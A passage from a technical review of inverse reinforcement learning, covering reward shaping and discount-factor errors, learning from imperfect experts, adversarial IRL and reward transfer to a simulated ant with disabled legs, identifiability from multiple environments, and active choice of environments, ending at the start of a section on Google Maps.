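| Action | True reward | Shaping with γ = 0.90 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
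| Switch from A to B | 0 | −900 | −900 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, going from A to B and staying there is worth −900 + 0.9 × 101/0.1 = 9, which beats staying in A, so the learned reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly. With the person's real discount factor of 0.89, the same plan is worth −900 + 0.89 × 101/0.11 ≈ −83. A machine planning for the person using this reward and the right discount factor would stay in A, which the person doesn't want.

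Errors in the assumed dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose a learner assumes that an action has a 10% chance of one outcome and a 90% chance of another. It can add 900 to the first outcome's reward and subtract 100 from the second's without changing the average reward it calculates. If the true chance of the first outcome is 11%, the same change raises the true average by 0.11 × 900 − 0.89 × 100 = 10 each time the action is taken.

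These examples need very large hidden rewards that happen to cancel out. In the two-state world, the plan reverses only if the potential is about 90 times the reward for being in B. A learner that favours small rewards would not choose such a potential, and one that assumes rewards depend only on the state could not represent its effect on the rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of these results, provided the set still includes the true reward.

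Another result in the 2024 paper concerns small errors in the observed policy. Suppose a soft-optimal person with η = 1 values one option 0.02 more than another and so chooses it 50.5% of the time. If the learner estimates 49.5%, it infers the opposite preference. STARC does not measure scale, so it counts this as the largest possible error, although the person barely cares which option they get. The result is correct, but it does not imply that every such error does much harm.

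Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The first criticism explains much of the disagreement, because the freedom to add shaping is what makes tiny errors in the discount factor so damaging, and assuming a unique reward removes that freedom. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number and no room for shaping.

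The choice of discount factor matters when the expert is a real person. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount vary widely, so a learner should try several plausible values and check whether its conclusions change.

### Learning from several imperfect experts

So far, each learner has needed a model of how one person makes mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for less. Someone declares how far each expert may fall short of the best possible result, without saying how or why. If expert k follows the policy π_k and may lose at most ε_k, the learner keeps every reward r for which

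(best possible value under r) − (value of π_k under r) ≤ ε_k for every k

This generalises the feasible reward set from the grid world, which had one expert and ε = 0. Each new expert adds a condition that rewards must satisfy, so the set can only stay the same or shrink.

The experts can perform poorly, as long as they have different shortcomings. Kim and colleagues tested this on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each of 20 experts knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. Because most experts ignore any given portal, a maximum entropy learner tends to infer that using it is undesirable. Under a reward that made a portal undesirable, the expert who used it would perform badly. Kim and colleagues' method would discard that reward if the expert's loss exceeded its declared limit.

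The researchers scored policies with the learned reward and measured the shortfall between the truly optimal policy and the highest-scoring one. As the number of experts rose from one to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. The pattern was similar when they trained a small language model to judge arithmetic solutions, with five experts who could each use only one of five tools correctly. On average, the model rated the correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, against 32% with maximum entropy IRL.

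The set still contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most clearly separates the experts from a policy known to be poor. Someone therefore has to identify such a policy, as well as declare the limits.

If those limits are too strict, they can exclude the true reward, and if they are too generous, they rule out few wrong ones. The guarantee for groups with no near-optimal expert requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some expert's limit be close to that expert's actual loss under a correct reward. When the losses are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. But this check requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad, which the experts' behaviour can't provide. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong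 and Mindermann's sense, though a supervisor may find it easier to judge how serious a trainee's mistakes are than to describe how the trainee thinks.

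## A simulated ant with disabled legs: carrying a reward to a changed body

Movements that a walking robot has copied from an expert can become useless if it loses a leg, but a robot that has learned the expert's reward can plan a new way to walk. This is the main argument for inferring a reward. It holds only if the learned reward doesn't depend on how the old body moved, and even a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly can fail that condition.

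In the two-state world, rewiring the controls in both states left an agent with a shaped reward stuck in A. A shaped reward can also cause mistakes in places where nothing has changed. Take the same shaped reward, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at B, and suppose the two actions swap effects only in A:

| State and action | Shaped reward | Led to | Now leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, switch | 9 | B | A |
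| A, stay | 0 | A | B |
| B, stay | 0 | B | B |
| B, switch | −9 | A | A |

In A, the agent again presses "switch" for ever, because collecting 9 each time adds up to 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

The agent even leaves B, where the controls still work as before. Leaving gives a reward of −9 but leads to a state that seems worth 90, so the move is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, while staying in B forever is worth 0. An agent that starts in B therefore gets a true value of 1 when it could have had 10.

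### Imitation by fooling a classifier

An ant-like robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, and the learner usually doesn't know the dynamics, so it can't solve for the best policy as it can with two states. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, handles this by learning a policy without recovering the reward. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, GAIL replaces feature matching with a comparison of how often the expert and the learner's policy take each action in each state.

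GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that they came from the expert. The discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity, and the policy tries to minimise it:

E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and λ sets its weight. In each round, the policy acts in the environment, the discriminator learns to separate its actions from the expert's, and the policy changes slightly to make them harder to separate. This small change replaces the full inner loop. Arnob (2020) notes in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment.

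Suppose the expert brakes in a certain state three times as often as the policy does. The best discriminator then gives braking there a D of 0.75, which trains the policy to brake more. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so it is useless as a reward for training another robot. Only the policy is left, and it is suited to the original body.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

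Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that training leaves a usable reward. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), uses

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

The learner's own policy π is known, so the discriminator only has to learn f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Maximising this total reward means maximising f plus an entropy bonus, so the policy becomes soft-optimal for the reward f.

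When training succeeds, D again ends at 0.5 everywhere, but here that means exp(f) = π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy, so f = log π_E(a | s). Since log 0 is minus infinity, the expert must give every action some probability. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, in the documentation for the software library imitation, therefore requires a stochastic expert.

On its own, f is a poor reward to carry elsewhere, because it contains nothing but the policy. Up to scale, it is the same as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for a soft-optimal expert, so an agent that maximises f keeps pressing "switch" in A after the swap. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term built from a learned potential h:

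f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The important restriction is that g depends only on the state. The grid-world section's calculation for state-only rewards therefore applies. If the expert makes the better choice 90% of the time, g must be 2.44 higher in B than in A, and so must h. The preference for particular buttons is in h, which the learner discards. After the swap, an agent that plans with g presses "stay" in A, which now takes it to B. If g could depend on actions too, it could equal log π_E with h at zero, and discarding h would not remove the preference for particular buttons.

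### When the split is guaranteed to work

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove that a learned state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state, the learner reproduces the soft-optimal expert's policy exactly, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

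The proof uses the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). If both rewards depend only on the state, this term can't vary with the action. So if each action leads to exactly one next state, all the states the agent could reach next from a given state must have the same potential Φ. The links between states extend this to every state, so Φ is constant, and so is the difference between the rewards.

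To see why the links matter, suppose an agent on a chequered floor has to step to a neighbouring square every time. Each step takes it to a square of the other colour, so no square leads to both colours and the two aren't linked. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from every white one is the same as shaping with a potential of 10 on white squares, so behaviour doesn't change. But if the agent can stand still in the next environment, it may stop on a black square and collect the extra 9 at every step.

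The proof also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes, although Fu and colleagues do not include this requirement in the theorem. If both actions in the two-state world were coin tosses between A and B, the states would be linked, but we could learn nothing about the expert's reward from its choices. Fu and colleagues do assume deterministic outcomes in a separate theorem, which shows that AIRL itself recovers the true reward up to a constant.

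They also state a converse, that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. This is too strong, because shaping is harmless under any dynamics if it depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the version that also used actions learned a shaped reward.

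They then ran two harder tests. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and has to go around a wall on the left during training but on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. In both cases, the learner infers a reward in the original environment and uses it to train a new policy in the changed one, without new demonstrations.

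One baseline was GAN-GCL, an earlier method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. Another was a policy trained with GAIL in the original environment and run unchanged in the new one. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | States and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
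| GAN-GCL | States only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | States and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | States only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | No reward, policy copied | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | True reward given | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as training on the true reward. The version that used actions learned a reward for following the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the disabled ant, only state-only AIRL produced any forward movement. The healthy ant had run sideways. In the videos on Fu, Luo and Levine's project page, the disabled ant turns around, then crawls backwards.

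The state-only restriction was not enough by itself, since GAN-GCL failed with it too. GAN-GCL also did badly on most tasks without any transfer, so it probably never learned a good reward. With AIRL, the ant reached only 41% of the score obtained with the true reward, so Fu and colleagues' description of AIRL's behaviour in these tests as "optimal or near-optimal" is fair for the maze but not for the ant.

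It may have helped that the reward term g was a plain weighted sum, which leaves little room to encode a particular gait. It may also have helped that the discriminator trained on policies from the previous 20 rounds as well as the latest one. If the discriminator trains only on the latest policy, the reward can lose the signals that guided earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch.

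### What a reward on states leaves out

A state-only reward can describe where the ant should go but not how much effort it should use. Suppose a gentle gait earns 5 for speed and loses 1 for effort, while a violent one earns 5.5 and loses 4. The gentle gait is better under the true reward, with a total of 4 against 1.5, but the violent one scores higher when only speed is rewarded.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) point out in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards for walking robots normally include a penalty for large torques. The ant's true reward therefore breaks the theorem's condition that reward depends only on the state. When they repeated the experiment, state-only AIRL scored 175.5 on the disabled ant, again 41% of the score from training on the true reward (432.7). They report that the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over,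 and they blame the missing torque penalty for the low score. When the reward could depend on actions, AIRL scored only 46.1.

Restricting the reward to states lets AIRL transfer it to a changed body, but can also make imitation worse when the body stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions but 891.9 with one on states only. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiments, the two scores were 1,826.3 and 121.1.

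Qureshi and colleagues propose a reward that depends on actions but uses empowerment as its shaping potential. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. The method also steers the policy towards states with high empowerment, to reduce overfitting to the demonstrations. It scored 348.4 on the disabled ant, which is much better than AIRL and 81% of the score with the true reward. It also imitated about as well as GAIL. However, no theorem guarantees that the learned reward will transfer.

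### Attempts to repeat the result

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) tested a different way to learn a state-only reward. Their method adjusts the reward until a soft-optimal agent visits the same states as the expert, and it has no separate shaping network. On the disabled ant, they compared it with maximum entropy IRL, which also used a state-only reward, and with AIRL, whose result they took from the original AIRL paper.

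| Method | Source | Score with learned reward | Share of score with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, states only | Fu and colleagues | 130.3 | 41% |
| AIRL, states only | Qureshi and colleagues | 175.5 | 41% |
| f-IRL | Ni and colleagues | 141.1 | 45% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, states only | Ni and colleagues | 145.5 | 46% |
| Empowerment method | Qureshi and colleagues | 348.4 | 81% |

The older maximum entropy approach did slightly better than AIRL. This suggests that much of the benefit in the ant test came from keeping actions out of the reward rather than from the adversarial training or the shaping term. All four state-only results are below half the score with the true reward, as we would expect if the learned rewards all lack the same penalty.

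Ni and colleagues had much more trouble getting AIRL to imitate the expert. Despite extensive tuning, their version reached 19% of the expert's score on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other tasks. They had replaced the original reinforcement learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience to learn from less practice, and combining it with AIRL may have caused the failure.

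Arnob also combined AIRL with soft actor-critic, and got good imitation by training the policy directly on the state-only reward term, without the shaping and entropy terms. In the transfer tests, the maze agent reached the goal, but its performance varied widely between runs, and the ant did not learn to run again after losing the use of two legs. Arnob started from the policy learned for the healthy ant, which may have limited how much the disabled one explored. Another possible explanation is that the original test was easier, since it enlarged the ant's other two legs while shrinking the disabled ones.

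How well a learned reward transfers seems to depend on how the body changes. In experiments in *oIRL* (2020), a reward learned with AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long.

Arnob's results also cast doubt on the reference score. With the true reward, soft actor-critic averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant, compared with the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues obtained with an older algorithm. If the two set-ups are comparable, AIRL's 130.3 is about 12% of what the disabled ant can achieve. Some of that gap may come from the algorithm that trained the new policy, since a better one might score higher with the same learned reward.

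### Is the theory or the training at fault?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the training is at fault. They note that several later users of AIRL found poor transfer and that some blamed the linking condition, which Zhang and colleagues consider too restrictive and hard to check. They replace it with a condition on the matrix P, whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy. With n states, they require

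rank(P − I) = n − 1

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. Most environments easily satisfy the rank condition, which roughly means that the expert's movements don't settle into two or more separate regions. Zhang and colleagues use random matrix theory to show that the condition almost always holds when P is large and randomly generated. They conclude that AIRL's framework isn't what limits transfer.

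But the chequered floor is a counterexample. A soft-optimal expert eventually visits every square, so the rank condition holds, yet the learner can raise the reward of black squares and lower the reward of white ones. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which drops the requirement that the two rewards agree for each action separately. The random matrices are also a poor model of a maze or an ant, because they let the agent jump from any state to any other in one step.

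Their advice doesn't depend on this proof. They recommend inferring the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from fresh experience, and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic. They argue that old experience can make the inferred reward unstable because the learner has to reweight that experience. For example, an action that was 5% likely when the agent took it and is 50% likely now counts ten times. Soft actor-critic doesn't normally use such weights, so this is at best a partial explanation of the failures. Still, the advice is consistent with the trouble Ni and colleagues had inferring rewards with soft actor-critic, and with Arnob's high score when training on a known reward.

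Zhang and colleagues report that the combination significantly improved transfer. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tests of the same combination on the original maze and disabled ant, on more complicated mazes, and on an ant with legs twice as long. The comparisons included a cloned policy and another IRL method that reuses old experience.

More recent work has looked for alternatives to adversarial training. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, say that alternating between updating the reward and the policy often makes training unstable. Their framework guarantees that updating the reward never makes the demonstrations less probable. The practical algorithm matched or beat leading methods at recovering rewards and imitating experts on simulated robots, and also worked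 on real animal behaviour. This makes training more reliable, but a reward that fits the demonstrations better can still depend on the original body.

Transfer remains difficult in 2026. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error caused by having limited demonstrations from which to estimate the reward from the error caused by having limited data on how the new environment responds to actions. It recommends taking the new environment into account while learning from the old one. This makes sense for the ant, because it doesn't matter if the learned reward is wrong about movements the damaged body can't make.

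Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, find reward transfer unreliable when a new environment combines dynamics and goals that the learner hasn't seen together. Their method trains one network to represent the dynamics and another the goal, so it can recombine the two. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots, but needed a small amount of supervision in the new environment, whereas Fu and colleagues' ant had none. Villin and colleagues instead collect more informative demonstrations by watching the expert in several environments.

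## One hundred mazes: choosing where to watch the expert

A learner can't determine the shaping part of the reward by watching an expert in one environment, however long it watches, but a second environment can reveal it. For example, in the two-state world with γ = 0.9, an expert with η = 1 wants to be in B and makes the better choice 90% of the time. With the original controls, it mostly presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B. After the rewiring swaps the two controls, it mostly presses "stay" in A and "switch" in B.

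This change rules out any reward that simply favours the buttons the expert usually pressed at first.

To see what is left, write the formula for a soft-optimal expert's reward once for each environment and set the two equal:

log π₁(a | s) + v(s) − γE₁[v(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + w(s) − γE₂[w(s′)]

Here v and w are the expert's soft values in the two environments. This example has four equations, one for each state and action, with v(A), v(B), w(A) and w(B) unknown. Solving them gives v(B) − v(A) = 2.44, so being in B earns 2.44 more per step than being in A, whichever button the expert presses. With one environment, we could get this number only by assuming that the reward didn't depend on the action.

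In any one environment, some changes to the reward don't affect the expert's behaviour, so we can't detect them by watching the expert there. If we watch the expert in two environments, the only changes we still can't detect are those that don't affect behaviour in either. Adding a constant to every reward is always one of these, but it never affects planning.

### When two environments are enough

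Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves soft-optimal behaviour the same in both. They prove that observing two soft-optimal experts with the same reward, one in each environment, then determines that reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in their dynamics or only in the discount factor.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, put the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a contain the transition probabilities in the two environments. Then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

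rank = 2 × (number of states) − 1

In the two-state world, the rank is 3, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, watching two experts was enough when one's moves went astray 20% of the time and the other's 40%. Watching two experts with different discount factors on the same grid was also enough.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward whenever the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else. For example, suppose the state includes the weather, which nobody can influence, and a person enjoys sunny days more whatever they do. This preference never affects their decisions, so we can't infer it from their behaviour.

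However, the missing information may be harmless. They also give a rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed experts leads to the best policy in a particular new environment. Roughly, the condition holds if watching an expert in that environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid world with wind, observing four experts who faced different mixtures of wind directions was enough to plan for any other mixture, although the reward itself remained unidentifiable.

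Knowing the reward's features can also make up for insufficient rank. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552, well short of the 799 required, because the firm can't control shocks to its productivity. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment), it became fully identifiable.

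### How different is different enough?

These conditions assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with a finite number of demonstrations, a pair of environments can meet the rank condition and still be almost useless.

In their example, every action in the first environment leads to A 75% of the time and to B 25% of the time. In the second, the percentages are reversed. The expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in B, but its actions don't affect where it goes, so it acts at random. Now suppose that in the second environment, one action in A becomes one percentage point more likely to lead to A. The rank condition now holds. But with η = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert chooses that action 49.8% of the time, while an expert with the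 opposite reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. A learner would need to see about 200,000 choices in A to tell the two experts apart with 98% reliability.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction hidden by one environment and a direction hidden by the other. It is always zero, because both hide the constant. The second is the smallest angle between hidden directions perpendicular to that first pair, so it shows how close the environments are to hiding a second direction in common. This second angle is about 84° for the two-state world and its rewired version, and about 0.4° for the example with a one-point difference.

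If both experts fall short of the best possible value by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, then in any new environment

loss ≤ C × ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. With the same C, reducing the angle from 84° to 0.4° makes this bound about 44,000 times larger. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for calculating how much data to collect, because C can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, η = 1 and rewards of up to 1, one of its factors is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst case and that better constants may be possible.

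In their experiment, one expert on a grid faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle, and the learned reward then worked better with a south wind and with rearranged controls. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle from the original is small.

### Letting the learner choose

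A researcher who can change the environment can choose where to watch the expert next. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that can ask for any environment. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states. When the choice is restricted, they propose picking the environment expected to rule out the most rewards.

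In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead look for the environment where uncertainty about the reward would do the most harm. Their learner keeps a collection of plausible rewards. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss across those rewards, then asks the expert for a demonstration in the environment where that loss is largest. If the same behaviour is optimal under all the plausible rewards in an environment, the loss there is zero and the learner has no reason to choose that environment.

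An experiment tested this in a maze with three goals and strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the others. The learner found all three goals in three rounds by blocking the ones it already knew about. It did not manage this when the walls were placed randomly.

On harder control tasks, they compared chosen environments with random ones. In both cases, the learner was a version of AIRL that fits one state-only reward to several environments, with a separate shaping term for each. Every method got 50 demonstrations. The table gives average scores in new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

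| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

On the two middle tasks, varied environments clearly helped, but choosing them carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. On Swimmer, copying the expert beat every method that learned a reward, because the expert's original movements still worked after the changes to gravity and the body.

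### Measuring what an environment can reveal

Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues, Villin and colleagues give a guarantee of how many demonstrations their method needs. Their learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = θ·φ, and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known η. They aim to minimise the largest loss in any environment on the list.

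They measure information by curvature, which describes how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment would respond to a small change in θ. Suppose the expert chooses once between two options and picks the better one with probability p. The curvature with respect to the difference in reward is then η × p(1 − p). With η = 1, this is 0.25 when the expert is undecided and about 0.01 when it picks the better option 99% of the time. An expert who almost always picks the same option shows which one it prefers but reveals little about how much. If the curvature in some direction is zero, the expert's behaviour in that environment gives no information about θ in that direction.

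Let H_P be the matrix of curvatures for environment P. Curvature adds up over rounds, so the total after k rounds, H_k, is the sum of H_P over the environments the learner has used. The learner's estimate of θ is more accurate in directions where H_k is larger.

The learner then calculates the information gain of each environment, which is the largest ratio, over all directions, of what the environment would add to what the learner already has:

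g_k(P) = max over directions u of (uᵀH_P u) / (uᵀH_k u)

Suppose the learner has accumulated information of 100 in the first of two directions and 2 in the second. One environment would add 10 to the first and 0.1 to the second, so its ratios are 0.1 and 0.05 and its gain is 0.1. Another would add nothing to the first and 1 to the second, so its gain is 0.5. The learner chooses the second environment, although it offers less total information.

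This rule suits transfer because the same ratio limits the loss. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in P is at most about g_k(P) × β², where β² depends on the noise in the demonstrations and hardly changes from round to round. A large gain means that behaviour in P depends heavily on something the learner has little information about, so a mistake there would cause a large loss.

The curvature depends on the true θ, which the learner is still trying to find, so a poor early estimate could lead it to choose environments badly. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the environments. It switches to the active rule once it has enough information in every direction that the environments can reveal.

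### Why the error falls as 1/n

In the example above, choosing the environment with a gain of 0.5 multiplies the information in its direction by 1.5. But the total in any direction can grow only in proportion to the number of rounds, so large multiplications have to become rare. After n active rounds, the largest remaining gain is at most about d × log(n)/n, where d is the number of directions that the list can reveal. With m demonstrations per round, and ignoring logarithms, the loss in the worst environment on the list is therefore at most proportional to

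d × d* / (n × m)

where d* reflects the noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the guaranteed loss. The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For a learner that only cycles, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d, because the learner keeps returning to environments with little left to reveal.

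The active rule therefore has a better guarantee only when there are more environments than directions. None of the experiments with diverse environments meets this condition. In the mazes, for example, 49 squares with five actions each give 245 unknown rewards, and one open maze can reveal well over 100 directions, so there are more directions than mazes. Villin and colleagues found the active rule's advantage in experiments, and it doesn't follow from their bounds.

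For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term, which depends on how much behaviour there responds to directions that every environment on the list hides. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, and only adding a different kind of environment can. A learner that has only watched the expert in the original two-state world faces this problem after the rewiring.

### The mazes

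Each maze was a seven-by-seven grid where the expert could move in four directions or wait. Waiting in any of three goal squares earned a reward, which differed for each goal. The 100 mazes had the same rewards and starting square but different walls. Some were nearly empty, some had long winding routes, and in about a third the walls blocked every goal. In each round, the learner chose a maze and saw one demonstration of 100 steps.

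When the learner used the active rule from the start, 20 demonstrations reduced the worst-case loss as much as cycling through all 100 mazes once. With a warm-up that took a third of the budget, the active method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. The theorems require the warm-up, but it didn't help in any of the tests. On a set of artificial environments, the loss after 100 rounds rose steadily with the length of the warm-up, and cycling throughout ended with about three times the loss of active choice throughout. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may already begin with environments that cover neglected directions, which would make a separate warm-up unnecessary.

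The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. These can reveal something about the rewards, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had said they give no information. If the goals are out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, a soft-optimal expert chooses all its actions equally often. This shows that the ordinary squares all have the same reward, since even a small difference would make the expert favour some of them.

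That inference depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might give up and stand still, search systematically for a gap, or get as close to a goal as possible. The learner would treat any of these as evidence that the person prefers particular squares. These tests used only simulated experts that fitted the learner's assumptions exactly.

Planning the whole sequence of mazes before seeing any demonstrations did not work either. In the mazes, this version of the method did worse than cycling, although it was competitive on the artificial environments.

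### Unseen environments, and why copying sometimes won

The artificial environments had 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues built two kinds of list, each containing ten environments. In "uniformly diverse" lists, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some environments were much more isolated than others. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

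| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With uniformly diverse lists, using several environments helped a great deal, but it made little difference which ones were chosen. With arbitrarily diverse lists, cycling through the environments barely beat behavioural cloning, and learning a reward helped mainly when the environments were chosen well. In those lists, the active learner concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to the rest.

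Principal angles don't explain the difference between the columns. The average second angle was only about 2° in the uniformly diverse lists and 33° in the arbitrarily diverse ones, yet rewards from the uniformly diverse lists transferred much better. The guarantee based on this angle uses only one pair of environments, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that it may be loose when there are more than two.

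IRL in one environment did worse than copying with both kinds of list. Villin and colleagues attribute its poor results to the bias from hidden directions, which affects the reward but doesn't by itself explain why copying did better. A likely reason is that planning can make errors in a reward more harmful. A planner looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward, so it may head for places where the learned reward is too high. When the controls changed only in A, an agent planning with the shaped reward left B, where nothing had changed, whereas a cloned policy would have stayed. Cloning also preserves any preference for actions with high immediate rewards, which remain good choices in many environments.

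The test environments may also have favoured copying. The ten training environments were deterministic, but in the new ones each action could lead to several states. Planning ahead helps less when an agent has less control over where it goes next.

All of these problems are small enough to store a separate reward for every state and action, and to plan exactly. The learner also has to know the dynamics of every environment on the list or be able to simulate them, and whenever its reward estimate changes, it has to plan again in each environment it has used. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to larger problems by training a neural network to produce the features and calculating the curvature only for its last layer, but they haven't tested this. The theory doesn't cover experts who always choose the best action.

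### One source and one known target

Sometimes the expert is available in only one environment, but we know where the machine will have to work. Demonstrations from one environment leave one free number per state in the reward, so *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes one number per state as given. In its medical example, this is the reward for giving no treatment, which anchors the other rewards. If the anchor is wrong, the learned reward may be wrong for the new environment, and more data won't reveal the mistake.

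The paper then compares two ways of using the data. The simpler one estimates the reward from the expert's environment and plans in the new environment as if that estimate were exact. The coupled method fits the reward and the new environment's values together. To a first approximation, this keeps errors in fitting the expert's data from carrying over into those values. Both methods still suffer if they have too little data to estimate the dynamics. The guarantees also require the expert's data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment. Villin and colleagues don't need this condition, and instead include the bias term for whatever their list leaves out.

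The test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the original simulator and 25,000 ordinary episodes from an altered version. In the setting where the new policy had to be least random, the coupled method reduced the average squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

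## Google Maps: the cost of planning at every update

The mazes in the last section had 49 squares, so the learner could plan again whenever its reward estimate changed. A map of the world's roads has about 200 million segments. Researchers at Google learned a reward for that map from recorded trips, and much of their work went into making the planning computationally feasible.

### How states multiply

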